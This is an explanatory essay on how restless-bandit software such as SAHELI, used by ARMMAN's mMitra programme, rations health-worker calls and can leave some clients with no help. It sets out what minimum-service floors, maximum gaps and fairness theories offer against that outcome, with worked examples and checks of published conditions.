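# Minimum-service guarantees for individuals when algorithms ration help

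## Why systems that ration human help leave some people with none

A minimum-service guarantee is a promise that each person in a programme will receive at least a stated amount of some scarce help, such as calls from a nurse or visits from a caseworker. Programmes have long rationed such help by rota, waiting list or staff judgement. Some now use software that predicts who will benefit most and directs help to them. This can increase a programme's total benefit, but it can also leave a large share of clients with no help, which a guarantee is meant to prevent.

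One example is mMitra, a free service that the non-profit ARMMAN runs in India to send recorded health advice by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. According to *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), a woman who enrols receives 141 recorded calls over 21 months, in the language and at the hour she chooses. About 22% drop out within three months, so health workers phone some women themselves to encourage them or to fix practical problems, such as a wrong delivery date or messages that come at a bad time. At the start of each week, software produces the list of women to phone, and the workers try each woman on it up to three times.

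The software, SAHELI, estimates how much a live call would increase each woman's future listening and puts the women with the largest estimated increases on the list. ARMMAN began using it in April 2022, and it had served more than 350,000 mothers when the research project behind it ended in the summer of 2025, according to Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*.

Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023) report in *Expanding impact of mobile health programs* that about 20,000 women enrolled each month in 2023, while staff could make 1,000 live calls a week. That is roughly one call for every five new women, so no method of choosing whom to call could have reached them all. But the method does determine whether people miss out by turn or luck, or the same kind of person misses out every time.

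### A programme with 100 clients and 20 calls

A smaller programme might have 100 clients and enough staff to make 20 calls a week. If the staff worked down the register, each client would get a call every five weeks.

SAHELI is based on a mathematical model called the restless multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of arms and must choose which to pull. In the small programme, each client is an arm, and pulling it gives that client the intervention, which is one unit of the scarce help (here, one call). The budget, k, is the number of interventions available in a round, so k = 20 a week for N = 100 clients. Each client is also in a state, and ARMMAN uses two. It counts a woman as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and as not engaged otherwise.

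The arms of a restless bandit can change state whether or not anyone pulls them, while in older bandit models an arm that nobody pulls stays the same. The restless version describes people better, since a client may drift away or come back without a call. The planner tries to maximize the total number of engaged weeks across all clients, regardless of which clients those weeks belong to.

Finding the exact best plan is infeasible at any realistic size. With 100 clients who can each be in one of two states, there are more than 10^30 possible combinations. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reviews the proof that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe makes it even harder to solve than the better-known NP-hard problems. Planners therefore use a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988.

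### The Whittle index

Whittle's idea was to value a call to each client separately instead of considering all the clients jointly. Suppose the programme receives a fictitious bonus, λ, for every week in which it leaves a particular client alone, measured in engaged weeks, as the benefit is. With no bonus, the programme should call her whenever a call does any good, but if the bonus is huge, it should never call her. Her Whittle index in her present state is the bonus between these extremes at which calling her this week and leaving her alone are equally good, counting the effects on all later weeks.

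A client who would benefit greatly from a call has a high index, because only a large bonus would make skipping her worthwhile. Each week, the programme calculates the index of all 100 clients and phones the 20 whose index is highest.

The method requires a property that Whittle named indexability, which means that as the bonus rises, the set of states in which it is best to leave the client alone can only grow. Without this property, there may be no single crossing point to use as her score. The ranking is also a rule of thumb, and it can fall short of the optimum for a given programme. Whittle expected it to approach the best possible result as the number of clients and the budget grow in proportion, and later work confirmed this under certain conditions.

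### Asha, Bina and one call a week

Suppose the programme has only two clients, Asha and Bina, and can make one call a week. Without calls, the two behave identically. A call helps Asha a lot and Bina a little.

| Client and present state | Chance of being engaged next week, without a call | Chance with a call | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha, not engaged | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Asha, engaged | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
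| Bina, not engaged | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bina, engaged | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

In a week when Asha is not engaged, a call raises her chance of being engaged the next week by 0.4. If the call works, the benefit lasts, because an engaged client has a 0.6 chance of being engaged the week after, compared with 0.1 for a client who is not engaged. This difference of 0.5 halves with each further week, so one success is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 engaged weeks in all. The call is therefore worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 engaged weeks, and a bonus of 0.8 would make calling and not calling equally good. (The sum can leave out later calls to Asha because, at that bonus, they would add nothing on balance.) The same calculation for Bina gives 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

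When Asha is engaged, a call raises her chance of staying engaged by 0.3. Her index is lower in this state, and at a lower bonus the programme would call her if she lapsed, so a lapse would lose fewer engaged weeks. With calls every week, the head start is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, one success is worth 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67, engaged weeks, and her index is 0.3 × 1.67 = 0.5. Bina's index is again 0.2.

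Asha's score therefore never falls below 0.5 and Bina's never rises above 0.2, so Asha gets the call every week, even when she is listening and Bina is not. Over the long run, Asha is engaged in 83% of weeks and Bina in 20%. Yet calling Bina every week would double her share to 40%.

The optimal plan would never call Bina either, so her exclusion is not a flaw of the shortcut. In this example, each call to Bina adds exactly 0.2 engaged weeks whenever it is made, which is always less than a call to Asha would add. Anyone who objects to the result has to object to the aim of maximising the total, or add another requirement to it.

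If 20 of the full programme's 100 clients are like Asha and 80 are like Bina, the 20 weekly calls go to the same 20 people every week. The other 80 get none for as long as the policy runs, which researchers call starvation. The size of the difference between clients' indexes hardly matters, because a ranking uses only their order. If Bina's index were 0.49 instead of 0.2, she would still get no calls. Waiting longer does not help her either, because it does not raise her index.

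### How much starvation the simulations found

The split is less stark when clients are more varied, but the same pattern appears in simulations. In *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Li and Varakantham (2022) ran an index policy on 100 arms for 1,000 rounds, with 10 pulls a round. An even split would have given each arm 100 pulls. Instead, about half the arms got none, while 30% got more than 50 each. The remaining fifth got at most 50 each, so the top 30% must have averaged about 300 or more.

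The length of the run does not explain this. In *Avoiding Starvation of Arms in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2023), a run of only 100 rounds with the same numbers of arms and pulls again left almost half the arms untouched, which the paper attributes to always picking the highest scores. A tighter budget seems to make matters worse. *Incorporating Healthcare Motivated Constraints in Restless Bandit Based Resource Allocation* (Prins, Mate and colleagues) models a health worker who phones tuberculosis patients to keep them taking their medicine, with 500 patients, 25 calls a day and a treatment of 180 days. An even split would have given each patient nine calls. Under the index policy, 76% of the patients got none, and the rest got a call every four or five days on average.

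The mechanism is more general than the exact shares, which deserve little weight. Prins and colleagues drew their patients' transition probabilities at random, and the shares would be different in a population whose members responded more similarly or changed places in the ranking more often.

Real programmes also concentrate help on some people, though the periods studied are too short to prove starvation. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes the field trial that led to SAHELI. Staff made about 225 calls a week to each of two groups of 7,668 women, choosing whom to call by index in one group and by order of enrolment in the other. After seven weeks, each method had reached about 20% of its group. The researchers had sorted the women into 40 clusters by expected behaviour. The index policy drew its calls from only four clusters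 in the first week and seven in the second, while the rotation drew from 20. The index policy also kept more women listening, which is the reason for ranking people.

SAHELI has a rule that reduces this effect. After a call, a woman cannot receive another for 12 weeks, because the team found that early repeat calls worked less well. A first call brought back 30% of the women who were not engaged, but a repeat three weeks later brought back only 20%. In the programme with 100 clients, a rule like this would be enough to end starvation, since after five weeks the staff would run out of clients they had not recently called. But such a rule moves the cut-off down the list only as far as the budget allows, and SAHELI's budget is far too small to reach everyone. Thirteen weeks of calls reach at most 13,000 women, while about 60,000 enrol in the same period.

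Those below the cut-off are not necessarily the poorest. ARMMAN wanted the calls to favour women with less income and schooling, and they did. Women with little or no formal education made up 2.8% of those enrolled and 5.5% of those called. But starvation happens to individuals, and a group can get more than its share of calls while most of its members get none.

### How neglect can become permanent

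In the simplest case, a starved client's index stops changing. Health workers in the tuberculosis model learn whether a patient is taking the medicine only by phoning, and between calls they rely on an estimated probability. Li and Varakantham's 2022 model works the same way. If nobody calls a client, the estimate settles at a fixed value (for Bina it would be 0.2, her long-run share of engaged weeks), and her index settles too. If it settles below the cut-off, she can be called again only if the others' scores fall.

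A person who is passed over may also get worse. Li and Varakantham describe a cycle in which people who never speak to a health worker decline until even a call is expected to achieve little, so the ranking passes them over again. They add that this could happen to whole communities. The argument is plausible, but their simulation counts how often each person is chosen for help and does not track such a decline, so it is evidence that some people are starved of help but not yet evidence of the cycle.

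The cycle also depends on whether a call can bring someone back from the bad state. Asha's index is higher when she is not engaged (0.8 against 0.5), so lapsing moves her up the list. Something similar happened in the field trial, where all of the index policy's first-week calls went to women who were not engaged, compared with 64% under rotation. The danger arises when a call can rarely bring people back, or when planners believe it can't.

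SAHELI had a rule of that second sort. It excluded any woman who had listened to no recorded message for six weeks. Such silence often meant a wrong number, a dead phone line or a woman who was not pregnant, in which case a live call would be wasted. But a mother who has lost interest, or whose husband keeps the phone, leaves the same record. If nobody reaches a low-ranked mother in the first weeks, she can drop out of the ranking entirely.

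A low estimate can also persist because it limits the data that could correct it. Estimating what a call does for a given kind of person requires records of calls to that kind of person. Mate and colleagues had so few records that they pooled the women into clusters, and even then some clusters had no usable record of calls and needed filled-in values. A group with a low estimate gets few calls, which provide little new evidence that might correct the estimate, so Bina's 0.1 could be wrong without the programme's staff ever finding out.

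### Queues

Everything so far has assumed that the same clients stay in the programme, but in many services people queue, get help and leave. Mate (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Finite Horizon and Streaming Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, points out that standard restless-bandit methods do not allow for arrivals and departures. In a version that does, people with little time left in the programme get lower scores. Niño-Mora recounts Klimov's classic proof that, for one family of queues, serving classes of customer in a fixed order of priority minimises the average cost of waiting. Nobody in a queue can keep taking calls as Asha does, but a fixed order can still leave the lowest class without help. Suppose the programme's 20 weekly calls go first to urgent referrals and then to routine ones. With 12 urgent and 6 routine arrivals a week, everyone eventually gets a call. If 20 urgent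 cases arrive every week, routine clients get none, and later arrivals go ahead of them until they give up or their need has passed. Index policies do not solve this problem. Sharma and Meshram (2026), in *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling*, found that for jobs with deadlines, the Whittle ranking earns the most reward but does not treat two classes of user fairly.

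## Deciding what each person is promised

To prevent starvation, a programme has to word its promise precisely enough for software to follow and an outsider to check. "Everyone will get some help" doesn't specify what counts as help, whether each client can hold the programme to it, or how long a client can go without help before the promise is broken. A person's floor is the least service that a precise promise entitles her to.

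### Calls, chances, waits and outcomes

The plainest floor is an amount of service. In the programme with 100 clients and 20 calls a week, each client might have a floor of 0.1 calls a week. Let a(t) equal 1 if she gets a call in week t and 0 if she does not. Over T weeks, the promise is:

[a(1) + a(2) + … + a(T)] / T ≥ 0.1

The programme can instead promise each client a minimum chance of a call each week. Under a probabilistic floor of 0.1, P[a(t) = 1] ≥ 0.1 in every week t, so the software can never rule a client out, though by chance she may still not get a call. Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021) designed a rule of this type in *Planning to Fairly Allocate* and tested it on data derived from sleep apnoea patients. For people who queue, get help once and leave, a maximum wait makes more sense. If a client joins in week r and gets her call in week s, the programme promises that s − r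 ≤ W, where W is the maximum wait.

These promises all concern service, but a programme could also promise an outcome, such as each client being engaged in at least 30% of weeks. Herlihy and colleagues prefer to promise service, because a programme directly decides who gets a call but has only indirect control over what happens next. People also differ widely in how readily they keep to a treatment, so equalising their outcomes could take a lot of help for little gain.

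The argument for promising outcomes rather than a share of service is that a share can be too small to do any good. Sharma and Meshram model a car-charging station where some drivers need a little power and have plenty of time, while others need a lot and must leave soon. Reserving 30% of the chargers for the hurried drivers guarantees them service, but many may still leave without a full charge. In simulations, a policy that aimed to give half of these drivers a full charge did so for more of them than the reservation did, though the station earned less than it would have with no fairness rule. A therapy service would face the same problem if it promised four sessions of a treatment that takes twelve to work.

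But the outcome policy gives extra priority only to cars that can still finish on time. A service that copied it would stop favouring anyone who could no longer reach the target, and those may be the people a minimum guarantee was supposed to protect.

Manupriya, Himanshu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness*, work out a more flexible promise. They imagine a budget that pays for projects, each of which benefits several people to different degrees. Every person is guaranteed a fraction, C, of the most she could expect if the whole budget went to her favourite project:

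expected benefit ≥ C × best possible expected benefit

If everyone's promised fractions add up to 1 or less, the planner can always keep the promise by funding each person's favourite project for at least her fraction of the time. If they add up to more than 1, keeping the promise may be impossible. For example, two people who each gain only from a different project cannot both get more than half of their best possible outcome.

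Under this promise, the same fraction can, oddly, entitle Asha to calls and Bina to none. At best, Bina is engaged in 40% of weeks, and she reaches half of that, 20%, with no calls. Asha's best is 83%, and she needs a call in about 27% of weeks to reach half of that, even if the programme saves the calls for weeks when she is not engaged. If the programme raises the fraction to three-quarters, Bina needs a call in 50% of weeks and Asha in at least 58%, so one call a week cannot cover both. For this purpose, it would be better to promise a fraction of the improvement that calls could bring. Half of Bina's possible improvement would take her to 30%, which requires a call every other week.

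An outcome promise is also harder to check. Bina's calls are easy to count, but the programme can only estimate how often she would have listened if she had received one every week, and it may have little data on clients like her. Manupriya and colleagues' software learns the benefits as it runs, and people can fall short of their guarantee in the meantime. The average shortfall shrinks towards zero over a long run, but that does not help someone who leaves early.

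### Individuals and groups

Sharma and Meshram's guarantees apply to classes of users, and much discrimination law also works by group. *Bi-Level Contextual Bandits for Individualized Resource Allocation under Delayed Feedback* (2025) defends group guarantees partly for this reason. It cites the four-fifths rule in US employment law, under which regulators look for groups whose selection rate is less than 80% of another group's. It adds that when results arrive late, a planner can't easily tell which individuals are alike enough to deserve the same treatment.

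A group guarantee can still leave some individuals without any help. Suppose the 100 clients live in two districts of 50, and the programme calls the same ten people in each district every week. The districts receive equal service, but 80 clients never get a call. Individual floors can prevent this but still allow large differences between groups. If every client has a floor of 0.1, the floors use ten of the 20 weekly calls, five in each district. The other ten could all go to one district, which would then get 15 calls while the other got five. Preventing both problems requires both individual and group guarantees.

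A group may also be owed something that none of its members is owed individually. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, give the example of two people who earn 20 on a joint project. The pair is owed the full 20, but neither person is owed that amount individually. Similarly, if a council pays for five calls a week in one village, the village has a right to five calls even though no particular villager has a right to one.

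Technical descriptions can hide this distinction. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* that minimum-share rules for bandits protect arms, which need not be individuals. In the programme with 100 clients, an arm is a person, but elsewhere it may be a treatment or a whole population.

### The period of the promise

"One call per ten weeks on average" sounds precise, but it could mean any of the following.

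| Meaning | Condition | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Average across clients | Weekly calls / 100 ≥ 0.1 | The same 20 clients get every call |
| Each client's own average over 100 weeks | [a(1) + … + a(100)] / 100 ≥ 0.1 | A client gets ten calls in the first ten weeks, then none for 90 |
| Maximum gap | a(t+1) + … + a(t+10) ≥ 1 for every t | A client waits nine weeks between calls, even if she lapses in the first |
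| Chance in every week | P[a(t) = 1] ≥ 0.1 for every t | A client gets no call for ten weeks or more |

The programme makes 20 calls a week for 100 clients, an average of 0.2 each, which is twice what the first condition requires even though 80 of them get none. Each of the other three conditions takes about ten calls a week, but they protect clients from different things. With independent weekly draws, a client with a 0.1 chance of a call each week has a 0.9^10, or 35%, probability of getting no call in a given ten weeks. At any time, about 35 of the 100 clients would have gone at least ten weeks without a call.

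Even a maximum gap needs careful wording. If the programme promises a call in each block of ten weeks, it can call someone in week 1 and not again until week 20. The promise has to cover every ten consecutive weeks, as in the table.

Long-run averages are weaker still. Sharma and Meshram's guarantees hold only as the number of rounds goes to infinity, so they put no bound on any finite period. A mother spends 21 months in mMitra, so an average that takes five years to reach the promised level doesn't help her. Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, raise this problem for minimum revenues, such as those a film platform might guarantee its suppliers. If the guarantee applies only to the whole run, the platform can repeatedly underpay a supplier and make it up later. They therefore add up the shortfalls from each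 round without letting later surpluses cancel them.

Chances raise a similar question. Le Blevennec's *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (2023) discusses a case devised by the philosopher Gerard Vong. Two sailors fall overboard, and the captain draws lots for the only buoy. Before he can throw it to the winner, two more sailors fall in, so he draws again between the winner and the newcomers. Everyone in a given draw has equal odds, but overall each of the first two sailors had a one-in-six chance and each newcomer had a one-in-three chance. Le Blevennec suggests giving the first winner better odds in the second draw, so that everyone's overall chance is one in four.

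A programme with a constant turnover of clients also has to decide whether to promise a chance of a call each week or over a person's whole stay. If everyone has a 10% chance of a call each week, someone enrolled for 20 weeks has an 88% chance of at least one call, compared with 41% for someone enrolled for five. To give both the same chance over their whole stay, the programme would have to give the person with the shorter stay a higher weekly chance.

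### Reasons for having a floor

Maximising total benefit guarantees nobody a minimum number of calls, because each call goes to the person it would help most. Equal service gives each of the 100 clients a call every five weeks, however little it helps them. Herlihy and colleagues contrast both with a prioritarian approach, which puts the worst-off people first.

Giving priority to the worst off can leave other people with no service, so it does not by itself support a floor. If the same 20 clients are in the worst trouble every week, they get all the calls, and those who are only slightly better off get none. Herlihy and colleagues avoid this by defining the worst off as the people whom the ranking would ignore. Priority then goes to the same people a floor would protect, but the definition measures only neglect by the software, and a client it counts as worst off may be doing well in every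 other respect.

On a sufficiency view, the only requirement is that everyone has enough. A floor fits this view closely because once everyone has enough, the programme can use its remaining calls to do the most good. However, defending a floor this way requires some reason to think that the chosen amount is enough. The floor of 0.1 used here is a share of the available calls, which does not show that a call every ten weeks would keep anyone engaged.

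The philosopher John Broome argued in *Selecting people randomly* (1984) that utilitarianism cannot adequately explain when fairness requires a random choice. In his theory, a claim is a reason to give someone a good because we owe it to that person, and fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. When a good cannot be divided, the nearest substitute is a lottery in which people with stronger claims get better odds.

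*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) turns this into two conditions for software: people with stronger claims must have a better chance, and everyone with a claim must have some chance. Suppose 20 of the programme's clients have claims four times as strong as those of the other 80. If chances were exactly proportional to claims, each of the 20 would have a 0.5 chance of a call every week, and each of the others would have a 0.125 chance.

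It is hard to say what determines the strength of a person's claim, and *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016) responds to critics who reject weighted lotteries. Jain and colleagues answer that every other way of allocating help also depends on uncertain judgements about what to measure. The strength of a claim also depends on what it is a claim to. Piller points out in *Treating Broome Fairly* that the young may have a stronger claim than the old to a reasonably long life, but not to medical attention. Likewise, Asha may have a stronger claim than Bina to help that works, but an equal claim to someone's attention. A common floor avoids some of this difficulty because it requires agreement only that every client has a claim to something.

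Broome's account of fairness does not establish a floor by itself. Piller explains that because it compares people with one another, a programme that gave equal claimants nothing would count as perfectly fair. Broome also holds that claims should be satisfied, but he treats this as a duty separate from fairness. Wintein and Heilmann make it part of fairness. They describe a man who owes one friend 20 and another 60 but has only 40 left. Paying them 10 and 30 is proportionate, but so is paying them 5 and 15 and keeping the rest. To rule out the second option, they add absolute claims, which a person holds regardless of what others are owed, and give these precedence over proportionality.

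A floor works like an absolute claim. Once the programme has promised Bina a call every ten weeks, it owes her that call even if Asha would gain more from it. The programme considers Asha's greater benefit only when it allocates the remaining calls.

### Calls that do less good

The most serious objection to floors is that they move help to people who benefit less from it. Each call moved from Asha to Bina loses at least 0.3 engaged weeks. Some field evidence also suggests a real loss. Verma and colleagues report that in the trial that led to SAHELI, calls chosen by index reduced the decline in engagement by 32.0% compared with no calls, while calls made in rotation reduced it by 5.2%, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.74). The direct comparison between the two also favoured the index, but less conclusively (p = 0.098).

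Broome himself accepts that benefit can outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that when we must choose between saving five people and saving one, tossing a coin would be the only fair procedure, but that we should save the five without tossing it.

Part of the reply is that floors need not use the whole budget. The trial compared assigning every call by ranking with assigning every call by rotation, but floors of 0.1 would leave half the calls to be assigned by ranking.

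Another reply, from Jain and colleagues, is that scores are only predictions. Several models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular person. If a programme uses the same model every week, a client whom the model underrates misses out every week. Giving everyone some chance of help spreads these mistakes across clients. This argument is strongest for clients the programme knows little about.

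Herlihy and colleagues cite reports of clinicians who suffer anguish when shortages force them to deny patients a treatment outright, and who may improvise inferior care instead. If staff depart from the list because they find it unacceptable, the programme will not get the full benefit of the ranking anyway.

None of this removes the loss when the predictions are good. If Bina does gain less from a call, the argument for her guaranteed minimum has to be that the programme owes her something. That argument would be weak if each missed call led to a death, but it is much more plausible when the loss is a few weeks of listening to recorded messages.

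### A rule against favouring the worse option

Some rules with "fairness" in their name give no protection against starvation. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, consider decisions such as which applicant should get a loan. Their rule is that, with high probability, in every round:

chance of A > chance of B only if expected reward from A > expected reward from B

The policy may never give a worse applicant a higher chance than a better one, though it may give both the same chance. Always choosing the best applicant satisfies this rule. So does calling Asha every week and never calling Bina, if applicants are compared by how much they benefit from a call.

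The rule protects people while the software is still learning. Until it has good evidence that one option is better than another, it has to treat them alike, which makes learning slower. With n options, Joseph and colleagues show that a fair learner may need on the order of n³ rounds to do reasonably well, compared with n for an unrestricted one. But the protection ends once the software has good evidence that Bina would benefit less, because it can then stop helping her.

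Whether a floor conflicts with this rule depends on the floor's form. A weekly lottery that gives Asha a 0.9 chance of a call and Bina a 0.1 chance satisfies both the floor and the rule. A maximum gap of ten weeks breaks the rule, because if Asha has received nine calls in a row, Bina must get the tenth with certainty, although Asha would benefit more. Under the rule this is unfair to Asha, since each week is judged separately and her nine earlier calls don't count. Judging each decision separately may be reasonable for loan applicants who compete once on merit, but it suits a continuing service less well, where a low expected benefit doesn't make a client less deserving.

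Xue and colleagues study a different requirement, that people with similar characteristics should have similar chances of getting help. This would prevent a sharp cut-off between the clients ranked 20th and 21st, but 80 clients who all resemble Bina could still have no chance.

### Checking the promise against the budget

Before making any of these promises, a programme should check that it has enough help to keep them. The committed share is the fraction of the budget that the floors use:

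committed share = sum of all floors / budget

One hundred floors of 0.1 add up to 10 calls a week, which is 50% of a capacity of 20. Above 100%, the programme cannot keep its promise, whatever software it uses. If everyone has the same floor, it therefore cannot exceed k/N, the number of weekly calls divided by the number of clients, which is 0.2 here. Herlihy and colleagues set the same limit for their guaranteed chance. Even below 100%, the programme may be unable to keep its promise, because clients with different maximum gaps may need calls in the same week.

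mMitra had roughly one live call for every five new women, so it fails the check. Promising each woman even one call would have meant a committed share of well over 400%.

The calculation also depends on whether the programme promises to dial a number or to speak to someone. If clients answer only 60% of calls, the 20 weekly calls produce 12 contacts. A floor of 0.1 contacts each still requires ten, so the share of capacity committed to the floor rises from 50% to 83%. Even an answered call may not reach the right person. When Verma and colleagues' interviewers phoned 3,024 women for a survey, someone answered in 84% of cases, but only 51% led to a completed interview. Rates for live service calls may differ, but a programme that promises conversations should count only conversations towards the floor.

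An average answer rate can make a promise look safer than it is. Suppose half the clients answer 90% of calls and the other half answer 30%. If the programme calls everyone equally often, 60% of its calls will be answered. But promising each client 0.1 contacts a week requires an average of 0.11 calls a week to a client in the first half and 0.33 to one in the second. The 100 clients together need about 22 calls a week, or 111% of the budget. Promising attempts instead would bring the committed share of the budget back to 50%, but the clients who seldom answer would then get a third as many conversations as the rest.

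## Setting a longest allowed gap: rotation rules

The simplest way to limit how long anyone goes without help is to take turns. Under a round-robin rule, the programme phones its 100 clients in a fixed order, 20 a week, so everyone gets a call every fifth week. The rule uses no predictions, so no client can miss out because the software underrated her, and any client can use a calendar to check that her calls come on schedule.

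The programme cannot guarantee everyone a shorter gap on this budget. With 110 clients, the same rotation would produce gaps of five or six weeks, so the programme could promise a gap of at most six weeks.

But round robin ignores need. If Asha stops listening the week after her call, she waits four more weeks for the next one, while the staff phone people who are doing well without calls. If the programme promises a longer maximum gap, it can assign some calls by ranking and recover part of the benefit lost through rotation.

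### Forcing only the overdue calls

Suppose the programme promises a maximum gap of ten weeks, so that anyone who gets a call in week 1 must get another by week 11. Each week, staff first call the people whose deadline has arrived, then give the remaining calls to the clients with the highest Whittle indexes. A client called before her deadline gets a new deadline ten weeks after that call. With 20 clients like Asha and 80 like Bina, those like Asha are ranked high enough to be called before their deadlines. Those like Bina each need a forced call every ten weeks, an average of eight calls a week in total, which leaves 12 a week to assign by rank.

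Li and Varakantham published a rule of this kind in 2022 under the name Fair Whittle Thresholding. It promises each arm at least η pulls in every L rounds. With η = 1, that is a maximum gap of L rounds. In each round, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It takes the arms one at a time and computes each arm's Whittle index from the current estimate of its state.
2. If an arm would miss its η pulls without a pull in this round, the algorithm puts it on the list and reduces k, the number of places left, by one.
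3. If the programme has an end date, the algorithm uses a lower index as that date approaches, because a call then has less time to pay off. Computing this index exactly is slow, so the algorithm reads it off an S-shaped curve.
4. It fills the remaining places with the highest-ranked arms.

The same method works for regions. When a region is about to miss its quota, the algorithm must call the region's highest-ranked member, which protects the region but not the other people in it.

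A promise of two calls in any 50 weeks can still leave a client waiting 49 weeks between calls. If the software delays every call as long as the promise allows, a client whom the ranking never picks gets calls in weeks 49 and 50, then in weeks 99 and 100. Any 50 consecutive weeks contain two calls, so the programme has kept its promise. A programme that wants the calls spread out should promise one every 25 weeks.

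### When it pays to wait for the deadline

There are three reasons to delay a forced call. The client may rank high enough to be called in the meantime. Each call also restarts her clock, so calling early means more forced calls in the long run. The third reason, which Li and Varakantham's proof concerns, is that the call may do more good later.

They take a client whose deadline is this week and move her forced call one week earlier. They prove that waiting is optimal under conditions that make a call's benefit grow while she waits. As long as nobody calls her, the estimated chance that she is engaged drifts towards a steady value. Waiting is better if the estimate is falling and calls do more for people who are less likely to be engaged, or if it is rising and calls do more for people who are more likely to be engaged.

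Asha fits the falling case. If she was engaged when the staff called, her chance of being engaged the next week is 0.9, and without further calls it falls towards 0.2. A call would raise her chance for the following week by 0.31 if her current chance is 0.9, and by 0.38 if it is 0.2.

The published conditions are stricter than this reasoning, however. Let p be the head start that an engaged client has over one who is not engaged when neither gets a call (0.5 for Asha), and let a be the head start when both get one (0.4). Let β be the value of an engaged week next week relative to one this week. In the falling case, when p is at least as large as a, the condition is:

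p × (1 − β) ≥ a × (1 − β × a)

Asha meets the condition only if β is below about 0.29, and no health programme would value next week so little. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so waiting may still be best for her, but the theorem does not prove it. The timing hardly matters for Bina, since a call adds 0.2 engaged weeks whenever she gets it.

The proof also moves one client's call at a time and assumes that moving it cannot improve anyone else's result. It does not cover weeks when more clients are due than the staff can call.

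### Counting the calls promised

Li and Varakantham give a condition for the promise to fit the budget:

k × L > N × (η − 1)

This is too weak. In L rounds the programme can make k × L calls, and it has promised η calls to each of N people, so it needs:

k × L ≥ N × η

Round robin shows that this is also enough, because any N × η consecutive places on a repeating list contain every name η times.

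The difference affects the paper's own experiments. Several use 100 arms, ten pulls a round and η = 2, with different values of L. The published condition requires more than 100 pulls in L rounds, and every row of this table meets it.

| L | Pulls available in L rounds | Pulls promised | Committed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 150 | 200 | 133% |
| 20 | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| 30 | 300 | 200 | 67% |
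| 50 | 500 | 200 | 40% |

With L = 15, giving each of the 100 arms two pulls takes 200 pulls, but the programme has only 150. At least 25 arms must therefore get fewer than two pulls in every 15 rounds. The printed constraint adds up L + 1 rounds instead of L, probably by mistake, but 160 pulls would not be enough either. The "strong" setting in Li and Varakantham's appendix has the same problem, because it requires two pulls per arm in each window but supplies only 1.3.

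The row for L = 20 is also odd, because the paper reports nearly the same reward there as for an unconstrained policy that can see every arm's state. Every pull at this setting is committed, so each one would have to be repeated on the same arm exactly every 20 rounds, forever, and the index could never change the schedule when someone's state changed.

One explanation is that the experiments enforced one pull per window instead of two. With η = 2, the published condition becomes k × L > N, which is about right for a single pull, and the appendix describes forcing a pull of an arm that has had none in the last L − 1 rounds. If so, the good results apply to a guarantee half as generous as the stated one. Either way, a programme copying the method should check its guarantee with the second inequality.

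### Deadlines that fall together

A promise can pass that check and still fail because too many deadlines arrive at once. Suppose the programme with 20 Ashas and 80 Binas starts promising ten-week gaps, and everyone's first deadline is week 10. The promise passes because the floors commit only half the budget. For nine weeks nobody is due, so the ranking gives every call to the Ashas. In week 10 all 80 Binas are due but the staff can call only 20 a week, so the last 20 get their calls in week 13, three weeks late. Fair Whittle Thresholding has no rule for this case, and its count of remaining places would fall below zero.

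Herlihy and colleagues explain why adjusting the scores, for example by raising a client's index as her deadline approaches, cannot guarantee that she gets a call in time. The Whittle method scores each client separately, but whether she gets a call depends on how her score compares with everyone else's. To guarantee the call, the adjustment would have to lift her into the top 20 whatever the others' scores were. Every other client would need the same guarantee, and if 21 clients needed it in the same week, the software would again have to break ties arbitrarily. Herlihy and colleagues also consider removing the bonus for leaving a client alone until she has had her call. That works for one client in isolation, but it fails for the same reason when clients compete for calls.

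Unadjusted scores do much worse. Herlihy and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs of clients. The clients in each pair competed for one call per round over 365 rounds. A maximum gap can be kept only if the neglected client's index overtakes the other's before her deadline. In 515 pairs, the two indexes never overlapped, so one client would get every call no matter how long the other waited.

The argument rules out guarantees that rest on separate scores, but a programme can also look at all its deadlines together. For each number of weeks h from 1 to 10, it counts the clients due within the next h weeks, including this one. The staff can make 20 × (h − 1) of those calls in later weeks, and any excess has to happen now:

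forced calls this week = the largest value, over all h, of [clients due within h weeks − 20 × (h − 1)]

If no value is positive, no calls are forced. Otherwise the staff call as many people as the largest value, earliest deadline first, and fill the other places from the ranking. In the example, the count first matters in week 7, when 80 clients are due within four weeks and the last three of those weeks have room for only 60. The staff call 20 Binas in each of weeks 7 to 10, and nobody is late. When all clients have the same gap, staff who follow this count can keep the promise for as long as they can make 20 calls a week, provided that no more than 20 calls are forced at the start.

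It does not find the timetable with the greatest benefit, which is harder than keeping to a maximum gap. Herlihy and colleagues wrote that problem as an integer program, a standard form for optimisation with yes-or-no decisions. The budget and gap rules caused no difficulty, but the expected benefit of each possible call depends on every earlier call, and the work of calculating it grows exponentially with the number of rounds. They solved the program for two clients over six rounds.

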